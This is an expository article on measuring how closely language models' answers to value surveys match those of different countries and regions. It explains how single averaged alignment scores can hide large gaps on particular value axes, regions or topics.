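# Measuring the alignment of language models by value axis and region, and what a single average score hides

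## What an alignment score measures and what a value axis is

Researchers study the values that language models express by giving the models questions from social surveys and comparing their answers with those of real respondents. The usual result is an alignment score, which measures how closely a model's answers match those of a human group. Alignment here means only agreement. A model's answers could closely match those of a population whose views are cruel or mistaken, so a high score is no evidence that the model is safe or morally right. Many studies average these scores over topics, countries or both to produce an aggregate score.

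A model can match a region's values well on one axis and poorly on another. In *EthosGPT*, Zhang (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer ten survey questions as an average person from each of 126 societies, then compared the answers with survey data region by region. For the African-Islamic region, a group of 26 societies that includes Jordan, Nigeria and Pakistan, Zhang rates the match as good on a scale from emphasis on religion, authority and national pride to secular-rational values. On a scale from economic and physical security to tolerance, participation and personal autonomy, the same region gets a "moderate mismatch", one step above the worst of Zhang's five grades. Averaging the two would give the region a middling result that is accurate for neither scale. Zhang remarks that an aggregated score may obscure such differences.

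Each of these scales is a value axis. An axis combines several survey questions or choices into one measure that places a person, a country or a model between two opposing values.

### From survey answers to a number

A survey question might have four ordered answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all". The researcher gives it to the model in roughly the multiple-choice form that human respondents saw. The model's answer may be a single choice or a set of probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and so to each of the letters A, B, C and D. For the human group, the researcher calculates the share of people who chose each option, usually giving some respondents more weight so that the sample resembles the population.

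Then the researcher needs a rule for turning the difference into a number, and the choice of rule matters more than one might expect. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, use the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that would turn one set of answers into the other, where shifting everyone by one option costs 1. With N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for a question is

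score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

and the alignment score is the average over all questions. Suppose every person in the group answers "a great deal". A model that always gives the next option along scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) also averages over questions, but it scores each one as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the two sets of percentages option by option and ignores the order of the options. Both of the imaginary models therefore score 0, even though one is a near miss and the other a complete miss. Ignoring order makes sense for questions whose options have none. Santurkar and colleagues have to handle unordered options separately, by leaving refusals out of the distance and placing a final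 hedging option such as "neither" at the middle of the scale.

Other studies compare only average answers. This is simpler, but a model that gives the same middling answer every time can match a country whose people are evenly split between opposite answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models' answers do vary much less than people's.

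All of these scores are based on survey replies. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the scores carry over to the essays, advice and emails that people actually ask models for.

### The World Values Survey and its two axes

An average over hundreds of miscellaneous questions does not show where a disagreement lies. Locating it requires value axes, and the most widely used pair comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has interviewed national samples around the world in waves since 1981. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Combined with the European Values Study, it covers 92 countries or regions and more than 156,000 respondents, according to the European study's *new dataset versions* notice. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and is scheduled to run through 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* description.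 Studies of language models therefore still mostly compare them with what people thought in 2022 or earlier.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to map the world's cultures on two axes. Their paper *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010) connects each axis with a stage of economic development. The traditional–secular axis reflects the change from agrarian to industrial society, in which religion, obedience and national pride lose ground to secular and rational values. The survival–self-expression axis reflects a later change, when people who grew up taking survival for granted begin to care more about participation, tolerance and choosing their own lives.

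Ten indicators fix a country's position. Eight are single questions and two are small indices. IFFS's *Inglehart's values*, a question list from a Swedish research institute, assigns five to each axis:

| Axis | Indicator | Answer toward the traditional or survival end |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional–secular | Importance of God | Very important |
| Traditional–secular | Abortion | Never justifiable |
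| Traditional–secular | National pride | Very proud |
| Traditional–secular | Greater respect for authority | A good thing |
| Traditional–secular | Autonomy index (qualities to teach children) | Obedience and faith over independence and determination |
| Survival–self-expression | Happiness | Not happy |
| Survival–self-expression | Signing a petition | Would never do it |
| Survival–self-expression | Homosexuality | Never justifiable |
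| Survival–self-expression | Trust in other people | One must be very careful |
| Survival–self-expression | Post-materialist index (aims for the country) | Order and stable prices over political voice and free speech |

A typical question for the traditional–secular axis is "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. For the survival–self-expression axis, interviewers ask whether most people can be trusted or one has to be very careful with them.

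The step from ten answers to two coordinates uses principal component analysis, a technique that looks for the weighted sums of the answers that capture as much of the variation between respondents as possible. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, a paper whose later version takes in models up to May 2024, rebuilt the map in this way. They put the ten answers on a common scale, extracted two components and rescaled them by the survey's official formulas:

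survival–self-expression = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

traditional–secular = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

Averaging over the people in each country gave positions for 107 countries and territories. To place a model, they ran its ten answers through the same weights. The score is then the map distance, the straight line between the model's point and the country's:

distance = √(a² + b²)

where a and b are the differences on the two axes. Here a low number means good agreement, the reverse of the two scores described earlier.

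The two components account for 39% of the variation in individual answers, so the map leaves out most of what distinguishes one respondent from another. Two models can occupy the same point and still disagree on particular questions. The axes do much better at comparing countries. Inglehart and Welzel report that in the 1990 data the two dimensions explained over half of the differences between 43 societies across many questions, and that country positions correlate at 0.92 (traditional–secular) and 0.95 (survival–self-expression) from one wave to the next. The average correlation for the ten individual indicators is 0.88. The differences between countries are also very large, with the share of people who call God very important in their lives ranging from 98% in some countries to 3% in others.

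The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) announcement describes the long drift toward secular and self-expression values as an "emancipatory moral progression". One can use the map's axes without accepting that judgement, because an alignment score needs only the positions on them. A model that is too secular for Jordan is wrong about Jordan regardless of the direction in which values are changing.

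### Default answers and country-prompted answers

"Cultural alignment" can mean two things. One is that a model's default answers, which it gives when nobody names a country or persona, resemble those of a particular group. The other is that its country-prompted answers, which it gives when asked to represent people of a named country, are accurate about that country. Santurkar and colleagues call the first representativeness and the second steerability.

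A model's default answers put it at a single point on the map. Countries are spread across the map, so a model close to Finland has to be far from Jordan, and no training could bring its default answers close to every country. Prompting the model separately for each of 107 countries gives 107 points, and in principle each could match its country.

A good result of one kind does not imply a good result of the other. Tao and colleagues measured both for GPT-4o, asking it first to answer as "an average human being" and then as an average human being born and living in a given country:

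| Country or territory | Map distance, default answers | Map distance, country-prompted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Mean of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

GPT-4o's default answers matched Finland's almost exactly, but they moved well away when it was prompted to answer as someone from Finland. The same kind of prompt changed Jordan from the worst match to a very close one. Naming the country improved the match for 71% of countries and territories, and the mean match also improved, but someone who had looked only at the default answers would have picked Finland as the country GPT-4o could best represent.

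A distance does not show the direction of the error in the prompted answers, and other studies have found errors in both directions. Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default it put 0.8% on "morally unacceptable", against about 31% of Russian respondents. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it put 73.9% there, more than double the true figure, and gave generalities about Orthodox morality and traditional families as its explanation. Abels and colleagues report the opposite error on the map for Google's much newer Gemma-4-31B, whose country-prompted answers moved toward the target country but stopped short of it.

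Naming a country in the question brings a model's answers closer to those of its people than translating the question into their language does, at least in the one model that Durmus and colleagues tested. When they asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers were still closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians.

The kind of alignment that matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks for help with a work email rarely mentions a country, so they get the model's default response. Tao and colleagues worry that such a user will seem more trusting, or more committed to gender equality, than they meant to. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for Ghanaian survey respondents will name Ghana in the prompt and needs the resulting answers to be accurate.

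### Hofstede, Schwartz and the Moral Machine

One alternative to the Inglehart–Welzel axes is the framework of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which describes national cultures by six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism versus collectivism, masculinity versus femininity (competition and achievement versus care and quality of life), uncertainty avoidance, long-term versus short-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, used this framework to test three models against the United States, China and Arab countries. Although GPT-4 is an American model, it adapted best to Chinese settings and had trouble with American and Arab ones.

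Shalom Schwartz's theory describes what individuals care about in terms of ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The circle has two broad axes, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and concern for others.

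With either framework, the researcher has to decide whose values to ask people about. The dataset in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) contains 21 Schwartz items and 24 Hofstede items, and participants answered each item twice, once for themselves and once for most people in their culture. The two sets of answers may differ, so a model could match one but not the other.

The Moral Machine, an online experiment created at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, records choices instead of opinions. Visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Studies that give language models the same dilemmas often track six attributes of the potential victims: species (human or animal), number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. A country's position on an attribute is the strength of its people's preference, such as how much more often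 they spare the young than the old.

### Early studies, 2023 to 2024

The first large comparison, by Santurkar and colleagues in 2023, covered only the United States. It used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls to compare the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to the general population's than any model's were. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match slightly, but the gaps between well-matched and badly matched groups remained. Splitting the scores by topic showed differences that the overall averages hid. Two OpenAI models that leaned liberal overall, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, matched conservatives best on topics such as religion. The group a model matched best overall was also its best match on only 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model.

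Durmus and colleagues extended the approach worldwide later that year, using 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the WVS. Their model's default answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. They still gave each country one score, averaged over all the questions.

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the two axes. They used ten wordings of the prompt for every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI had by then withdrawn. All five models leaned toward self-expression. Their positions on the traditional–secular axis varied, with no trend over time. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o came out more secular, GPT-4-turbo more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 near the world average. The self-expression lean might come from the English prompts, the training text or the developers' values, and the study could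 not separate these.

The pattern has since held up on a wider set of models. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested twelve, including Chinese and European ones, and placed ten on the map; the other two refused too many questions. All ten leaned toward self-expression, though by widely varying amounts, from 0.88 to 6.05. On the traditional–secular axis, even the direction varied. GPT-4o-mini scored −1.72, nearly two units more traditional than the larger GPT-4o, while Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, scored 3.96.

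## How an average hides a gap on one axis

Suppose that researchers test two models, A and B, on two regions and two value axes, with each axis running from 0 to 1. The absolute gap is the distance between the model's position on an axis and the position of the region's people, whichever way the error runs. These are the results:

| Model and region | Traditional–secular gap | Survival–self-expression gap | Mean |
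|---|---|---|---|
| A, region X | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, region Y | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, both regions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B, region X | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| B, region Y | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| B, both regions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Model A is moderately wrong in all four cells, while Model B is almost exactly right in two and very wrong in the other two. Both models have an overall mean of 0.20, and every region mean and axis mean is also 0.20, so the difference between the models is visible only in the individual cells.

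In region X, model B is the better choice for questions about religion and authority but a much worse choice for questions about tolerance. In region Y, the reverse is true. A study that gives each country one score, as Durmus and colleagues did, could not reveal these differences, and neither could a study that gives each axis one worldwide score.

### Strength on one axis offsets weakness on another

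In region X, model B's near-perfect result on the traditional–secular axis offsets its poor result on the survival–self-expression axis, because in a mean, 0.18 less error on one axis cancels 0.18 more on the other. But a user who asks how people in region X feel about homosexuality isn't helped by the model's accuracy about how religious they are.

In real regions, a high grade on one axis can similarly offset a low grade on the other. GPT-4's grades on the two axes differ in six of the eight regions that Zhang graded, including the African-Islamic region. Catholic Europe gets a "moderate mismatch" on the traditional–secular axis and "strong" on the other, while the English-speaking countries get "mixed" and "good". Numbering the five grades from 1 to 5 gives both regions an average of 3.5, although only Catholic Europe has a mismatch.

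The mean does limit how bad the weaker axis can be. Turn each gap into a score by subtracting it from 1, so that model A scores 0.80 in every cell and model B scores 0.98 or 0.62. With K axes and a mean score of s, the scores add up to Ks. All but one of the axes can contribute at most 1 each, and the last one has to supply the rest:

worst axis ≥ max(0, Ks − (K − 1))

For two axes with a mean of 0.8, the worst axis can be as low as 0.6, and model B comes close to that limit. The limit falls to 0.4 for three axes, 0.2 for four, and 0 for five or more. A model that averages 0.8 on six axes, such as Hofstede's, could therefore score 0 on one of them. The average on six axes would have to be at least 0.933 to rule out any score below 0.6. These limits don't estimate how likely such low scores are. Other ways of combining axes, such as the geometric mean or the score of the worst cell, penalise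 a weak axis more heavily.

### Gaps in opposite directions cancel

A signed gap keeps the direction of the error. On the traditional–secular axis, it is positive when a model is too secular and negative when it is too traditional. Suppose model A is too secular by 0.20 in region X and too traditional by 0.20 in region Y. Its mean signed gap on that axis is 0, which looks perfect even though the model is wrong about both regions. Unlike offsetting, this cancellation doesn't require the model to do well anywhere.

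Researchers average signed gaps to find out whether a model leans one way in general. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, did this for four recent models. They asked each model to estimate how adults in 40 countries would answer the WVS questions, then placed the estimates on a map where the average country lies 0.40 from the centre. For Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, the mean signed gap was 0.000 on the survival–self-expression axis and −0.047 on the traditional–secular axis. If Gemini had made the same error for every country, its map distance would have been 0.047 each time, but the actual mean distance was 0.153. The excess must come from errors that point in different directions for different countries, though the averages do not show how much of it lies on each axis.

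One source of such errors is compression, a tendency to place countries closer together than surveys do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a mean signed gap of only −0.049 on the traditional–secular axis, but it spread the countries just 0.65 times as widely as the survey did. Suppose Claude shrank all the differences between countries in the same proportion. A country one standard deviation more secular than average would then come out 0.163 too traditional, and a country equally far to the traditional side would come out 0.065 too secular. These two errors partly cancel, leaving an average of −0.049.

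The remedy is to report the mean absolute gap next to the mean signed gap. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes this for changes in benchmark scores, and the arithmetic carries over. If the mean absolute gap is a and the mean signed gap is g, then

average overshoot = (a + g) / 2

average undershoot = (a − g) / 2

where both averages run over all the cells. For model A, with a = 0.20 and g = 0, this gives 0.10 in each direction. The cancellation can be large in practice. Reynolds cites a dataset whose creators added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the scores before and after. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change was 0.0068, while the median of the average change per question was 0.0678, ten times as much.

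If the old and new versions of a model both have a gap of 0.38 in the same cell, the change in that cell is zero, and a report on what has improved or worsened will omit the gap. Reynolds constructs a case like this, in which ten of 100 test items go badly wrong under both conditions and every measure of change is still zero.

Averaging over several models is risky for similar reasons. The four models that Daryani and colleagues tested placed Egypt an average of 0.302 from its surveyed position. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to that average, but Gemini was off by 0.119 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus by 0.479. An average can also create a pattern that does not hold for the individual models. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models with respondents to the European Social Survey and found that, on average, the models matched the youngest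 and oldest generations worst. This result came from combining models whose age patterns diverged, so how well a model matches a young or old person's values depends mainly on which model they use.

### An axis with more questions dominates

Many studies average over questions instead of axes, which weights each axis by its share of the questions. Suppose a survey has 18 questions on one axis, where a model scores 0.90, and 2 on another, where it scores 0.30. The average over questions is 0.84, while the average over axes is 0.60.

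The same imbalance would distort the comparison of regions. If 18 of 20 questions concern the traditional–secular axis, model B scores 0.944 in region X and 0.656 in region Y, while model A still scores 0.80 in both. Model B now looks excellent in one region and mediocre in the other, although its errors are the same size in both regions and only the axes are swapped.

Even the standard WVS map has this kind of imbalance. Daryani and colleagues split the ten indicators into 13 components, eight on the traditional–secular axis and five on the other. They average within each axis first, so the two axes count equally in the map distance. Pooling all 13 components would have given the traditional–secular axis 62% of the weight.

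Weights also matter within an axis. Four of the eight traditional–secular components come from a single question about which qualities children should learn, so that question makes up half of the axis. If its answers were instead combined into one of five equally weighted indicators, it would make up a fifth. Missing data can shift the balance further. For Iraq, Daryani and colleagues had to drop several components, including the importance of God and respect for authority, and three of the five that remained were about children's qualities. A gap for Iraq on this axis therefore doesn't measure quite the same thing as a gap for Germany.

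A study's mix of questions can affect not only its alignment scores but also how important nationality seems. Of the 47 questions that Wightman and colleagues used, 21 came from a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of basic values, and the rest covered subjects such as trust, climate change and gay rights. On the questions that all ten models answered, a respondent's country alone explained between 15% and 22% of the variation in alignment scores for most models. On just the Schwartz questions, it explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for two settings of Mistral's medium-sized model.

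A topic can also be lost if a model declines to answer a question and the researcher drops it, which sets the question's weight to zero. Wightman and colleagues excluded eight questions because at least one model had not answered them, and most of these concerned controversial topics or specific institutions. Excluding them slightly lowered the overall scores of nine out of ten models, although one might have expected it to raise them. Finding the effect required calculating the scores both with and without those questions.

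Weighting the axes equally is also a choice, since someone studying religious advice might reasonably care more about one axis than the other. Whatever the weights, readers should be able to see them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to explain how aggregate and subgroup results relate, and to state whether and how they weighted the results.

### Populous or heavily sampled groups dominate

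An average score depends on how much weight each person gets, as well as each question. An average over everyone in the world would mostly reflect a few populous countries, while one over everyone in a dataset reflects whichever groups supplied the most data.

Suppose 90% of the respondents live in region X. Model B's gap, averaged over respondents, is then 0.056 on the traditional–secular axis and 0.344 on the survival–self-expression axis. These averages almost completely hide the large gap on religion and authority in region Y, and the overall mean is still 0.20.

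Wightman and colleagues left out the survey's population weights so that large countries would not drive their results. They did use weights that make each national sample resemble that country's population. But without population weights, a country's influence on the overall average still depends on how many people the survey interviewed there. Giving every country the same influence requires averaging within each country first and then across countries.

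*DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is an extreme example. It contains 23,763 test questions built from the profiles of 1,396 users born in 74 countries and regions. A panel of three language models judged whether each answer suited the user's preferences. These preferences concern qualities such as creativity and factuality, so the benchmark tests personalisation more than value axes. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on 79.27% of questions overall, but none of the five models tested got above 5.6% for users born in Honduras.

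The average hides the result for Honduras, but that result is itself weak evidence. The lowest and highest percentages for Honduras, Brazil and Kenya are all multiples of one-eighteenth, and the average user accounts for 17 questions, so the Honduran figure may well describe one person. If a model went from failing all 18 questions to passing them all, its overall score would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Liang and colleagues warn that some countries have few users and that their scores are only signals of possible disparities. A group this small barely affects the average and can't be judged separately without more data.

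The problem is older than language models. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) recounts that tests of commercial face-recognition systems relied on aggregate error rates for decades. The US standards agency NIST did not run its own evaluation by sex, age, race and country of birth until 2019.

### Map distance and the largest single gap

Map distance distinguishes models A and B better than a mean does. In each region, model A's distance is √(0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.283, and model B's is √(0.02² + 0.38²) = 0.381. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so for a given total error, the distance is smallest when the error is split equally between the axes.

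However, model B's distance is 0.381 in both regions, even though it fails on a different axis in each. The distance also doesn't show that the model fails on only one axis per region. A model with gaps of 0.269 on both axes would have the same distance but no serious failure on either.

With K axes and a map distance of d, the largest single gap must lie within these limits:

d / √K ≤ largest gap ≤ d

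The largest gap on any one axis equals the overall distance d when all the error is on that axis, and d/√K when all K axes have the same gap. With two axes, the largest gap is therefore at least 71% of the distance. With six, it could be as little as 41%.

These limits can be informative when the distance is large. Daryani and colleagues found that Gemini placed Thailand 0.462 from its surveyed position, so the gap on at least one axis was 0.327 or more. That is about one standard deviation of the differences between countries on either axis. Identifying which axis had the larger gap would require the separate gaps.

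### The case for averaging

Averages are usually defended as less noisy than their parts because averaging reduces random error. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent measurements, so an average of 16 equally noisy questions has a quarter of the random error of one. Averaging does not remove a consistent error, though. If model B's gap of 0.38 reappears every time researchers rerun the test and resample the respondents, it is not noise. To justify averaging as a way to reduce noise, researchers would need to show that the differences between cells are no larger than such reruns produce by chance.

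Weighting the axes equally balances the score but can make it noisier. In the survey with 18 questions on one axis and 2 on the other, equal weighting lets those 2 questions determine half the score. If all the questions are equally noisy and independent, the random error of the axis average is two-thirds larger than that of the question average. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) found a similar effect in HELM, a large suite of language-model tests. Counting each sub-test separately, instead of first averaging related sub-tests into groups, cut the error rate in comparisons between top models from 22% to 14%. The paper still suggests reporting the grouped scores alongside the total. For value surveys, a better solution is to write more questions for the axis that has fewer.

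Averages also make models easy to compare. A region-by-axis table may not rank them, because each model can be better in some cells. If one model is at least as good as another in every cell and better in some, it ranks higher under any positive weights, and the average is a fair summary. Otherwise the ranking depends on the weights, and a study should show that the ranking holds under reasonable changes to them.

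A ranking can be correct overall and still mislead someone with a particular use in mind. Gemini had the lowest mean distance of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested, although its lead over Claude was not statistically significant. For the Philippines, however, Gemini had the largest error of the four, at 0.187 against Claude's 0.045. Reynolds argues that aggregation is harmless only when it does not erase distinctions that a later use of the result will need. Here, the overall ranking erases a regional difference that someone choosing a model for the Philippines would need to see.

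The strongest reason to accept an average would be that the gaps on different axes rise and fall together. If the gaps on two axes have a mean of m and differ by D, they are m + D/2 and m − D/2, so the average omits only D. D is 0 for model A and 0.36 for model B. An average is a good substitute for the separate gaps if D is small in every region.

A high correlation between the axes does not show that a model does equally well on both. Suppose a model's gaps in three regions are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.22 on one axis, and 0.22, 0.32 and 0.42 on the other. The correlation is perfect, but the gap on the second axis is always 0.20 larger. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) offers a more direct measure of how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. Across 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, it found large differences in how well the overall score represented the parts.

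In the results of Daryani and colleagues, Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.5 lean toward traditional values by almost the same amount, between 0.046 and 0.049, but their leans toward self-expression are 0.000, 0.043 and 0.085. Knowing the error on one axis would not have helped anyone guess the error on the other, though a few models are limited evidence. Tests of ability provide some support for averaging. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that a few benchmark scores can predict many others, and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, found no clearly distinct abilities behind one exam's subject scores. But a more capable model tends to improve at most subjects at once, and there is no similar reason why a model that is accurate about a country's religiosity should also be accurate about its level of trust.

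## Choosing the axes, the survey questions and the groups

A region-by-axis table shows gaps only for the axes and groups its designers include. Before testing any model, they have to choose the value axes, the questions for each axis, and the people whose answers the model should match. Each choice can hide a gap by averaging over it, just as an overall score can.

### Two axes, six dimensions or single topics

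Using two broad axes and eight regions keeps the table to 16 cells, while six axes and 107 countries would make 642. Broad axes are also more stable, since countries' positions on the two Inglehart–Welzel axes change less between survey waves than their answers to single questions do.

The drawback is that errors can cancel out within an axis. If a model portrays a country's people as less religious and prouder of their nation than they are, the two errors could offset each other and place them at exactly the right point on the traditional–secular axis.

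A broad axis also requires the model to answer every question. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two of their models on the map because Llama3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion in every wording, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one about national pride. A topic-by-topic comparison could still have used the questions these models did answer.

Six dimensions separate more topics, but fewer questions support each one. In Hofstede's questionnaire, four questions determine each dimension. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* gives the formula for power distance, leaving out a constant:

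power distance = 35 × (question 7 − question 2) + 25 × (question 20 − question 23)

Answers range from 1 to 5. If a model misjudges the average answer to question 7 by 1, its score is off by 35 points on an index that usually runs from about 0 to 100.

More questions don't guarantee a sound axis either. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to build six axes from the WVS, one for each moral concern in moral foundations theory: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Three language models assigned 88 of 239 survey questions to an axis by majority vote. The researchers then checked the results against a questionnaire designed for the theory, in the 15 countries that both covered. Only loyalty, authority and sanctity passed. The care axis had ten questions, as many indicators as the whole Inglehart–Welzel map,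 but some were about charity and the environment, and countries that scored higher on these tended to score lower on the questionnaire's own care questions. A gap on that axis would have been a poor measure of how well a model understood care.

The two axes are a sensible start for comparing countries, if the study also publishes the gap on each question behind them. Someone who wants to know how a model handles one topic, such as gay rights, should look at the questions on that topic.

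### Whether an axis means the same thing in every country

One indicator on the survival–self-expression axis is whether a person has signed a petition. Suppose the possible answers are "would never do it", "might do it" and "have done it". Suppose also that signing is routine in country X, while the police in country Y keep lists of people who sign. Two people who care equally about having a say could give different answers because of where they live.

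Measurement invariance means that a question relates to the underlying value in the same way in every country. A simple model of the petition question is

average answer = baseline + slope × underlying value

where the underlying value runs from 0 to 1. Let it be 0.5 in both countries and the slope be 1, with a baseline of 1.5 in X and 1.1 in Y. The average answers are then 2.0 and 1.6, and the whole difference comes from the police.

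Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance. Configural invariance requires the same questions to belong together in every country. It would fail if Y's ruling party organised the petitions, so that signing one indicated obedience. Metric invariance also requires equal slopes, which X and Y have. Scalar invariance, which is needed to compare national averages, requires equal baselines as well, and X and Y lack them.

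The WVS axes may not meet even the weaker levels of invariance. According to Wightman and colleagues, Alemán and Woods (2016) concluded that the survey's value orientations lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls an earlier attempt to test self-expression values in which the questions behaved so differently across countries that the statistical models never converged.

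Welzel and Inglehart, who created the axes, reject the test itself in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015). They object to the assumption that questions must correlate among individuals before anyone may use them to compare countries, and argue that patterns between countries exist in their own right. For example, people who sign petitions might be no more tolerant than others in their country, even if countries with more petition-signing are more tolerant on the whole. They propose external linkage, meaning whether a scale correlates with the things theory predicts it should, as the main criterion of validity instead of internal convergence. In a response that Rudnev posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complains that the demand for internal coherence leads scholars to discard scales that have such external links.

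External linkage is a useful test, but it can't rule out the problem in the petition example. If police lists are more common in poor countries, answers about petitions will track economic development even if values do not.

In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) call the problem overstated. They argue partly that value scales are formative, meaning that the answers together define the value, much as income, education and occupation might define social status. The answers on such a scale need not correlate. In a reflective scale, the underlying value causes the answers, so they should correlate. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical support for treating values as formative and ignore the difficulties this creates for validation. This matters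 when choosing survey questions, because if the questions define the value, it is hard to show that one of them doesn't belong.

Schwartz's questionnaire has done better, at least in Europe. Wightman and colleagues cite two studies, from 2008 and 2011, both co-written by Schwartz, that found stronger cross-national validity and metric invariance for the 21-question version in the European Social Survey. Metric invariance still doesn't justify comparing averages, and people also differ in how they use a rating scale. GESIS, a German social science institute, therefore recommends subtracting each person's average rating from their score on each value. Someone who rates everything 5 or 6 and someone who rates everything 3 or 4 then get the same profile if they rank the values alike. A model scored this way has to match people's priorities, but not how high their ratings are overall.

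The dispute matters more for an alignment score when the study uses a model's default answers than when it prompts the model to represent a country. If a model prompted to represent country Y gives an average of 2.0 on the petition question, it is wrong about Y's answers by 0.4, regardless of what petitions mean there, but it may still be right about the underlying value. A model that answers 2.0 by default would seem to match X perfectly and miss Y by 0.4, even though people in both countries have the same values. Claims that a model's own values are closer to one country's than another's therefore need scalar invariance, and the evidence for it is weakest outside the rich democracies.

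### Questionnaires or concrete situations

Most of this research uses surveys because no other source covers so many countries in a comparable form. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) argues for surveys on the grounds that conversations and everyday decisions also express values, but the available collections of them lack broad coverage, a common structure and enough detail about who the people are. It also repeats its analysis on a second survey with different topics, the International Social Survey Programme, and finds that the main inequalities between countries remain.

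The weakness of questionnaires is that they are abstract. If someone rates family duty and independence as equally important, the rating is little help in predicting what they will do when their parents object to a job offer abroad.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* introduced the Re3Culture dataset in October 2026. It covers communities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and can be used to compare people's questionnaire answers with the same people's responses to concrete questions. The paper's summary gives more than 700 participants, but its detailed count is 924 (210 Chinese, 186 Japanese, 186 South Korean and 342 Singaporean). All of them completed the Schwartz and Hofstede questionnaires. About 500, judging by the average number of answers per person, also responded to concrete questions that they considered realistic and important in their culture. They ranked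 the values that guided their judgement and wrote an answer, once for themselves and once for their community. One Singaporean participant, asked whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight, ranked modesty first for the community but rewarding competence first personally.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 assign each chosen value to one of Schwartz's ten values. Whenever a participant ranked one value above another in a situation, the researchers checked whether that person's questionnaire answers put the two in the same order. They did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Questionnaires from people with very different profiles matched less often, so a participant's own answers do help predict how they rank values in a situation, but only slightly.

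Some of the weakness may come from the method. GPT-5.4 had to fit each value into a single category, and the researchers chose questions on which values conflict. How bad 53% is also depends on how consistently people rank values when they meet the same situation twice. The figure is also for individuals, and much of what makes one person unpredictable averages out over a whole country.

Averaging over more people does not remove differences between topics. Across the four communities, conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but self-direction had much more weight in questions about personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). A single national profile would therefore rank the two values wrongly for one of these topics.

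*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports a similar problem with models, which often express different values in questionnaires than in open-ended conversations. One alternative is to compare the values in texts that people and models write. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* did this for 12 models and four cultures, and its method predicted the models' culturally related behaviour better than existing methods. It shares several researchers with Re3Culture, so the two results aren't fully independent.

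Situations also have a drawback, because groups differ in which ones they consider revealing. In Re3Culture, Singaporeans chose questions about religion 2.07 percentage points more often than the four-community average, and Chinese participants chose questions about family 1.27 points more often. Letting each community choose makes the questions more relevant but the cells harder to compare. Using a common set of situations and scoring local additions separately would keep some of the relevance and some of the comparability.

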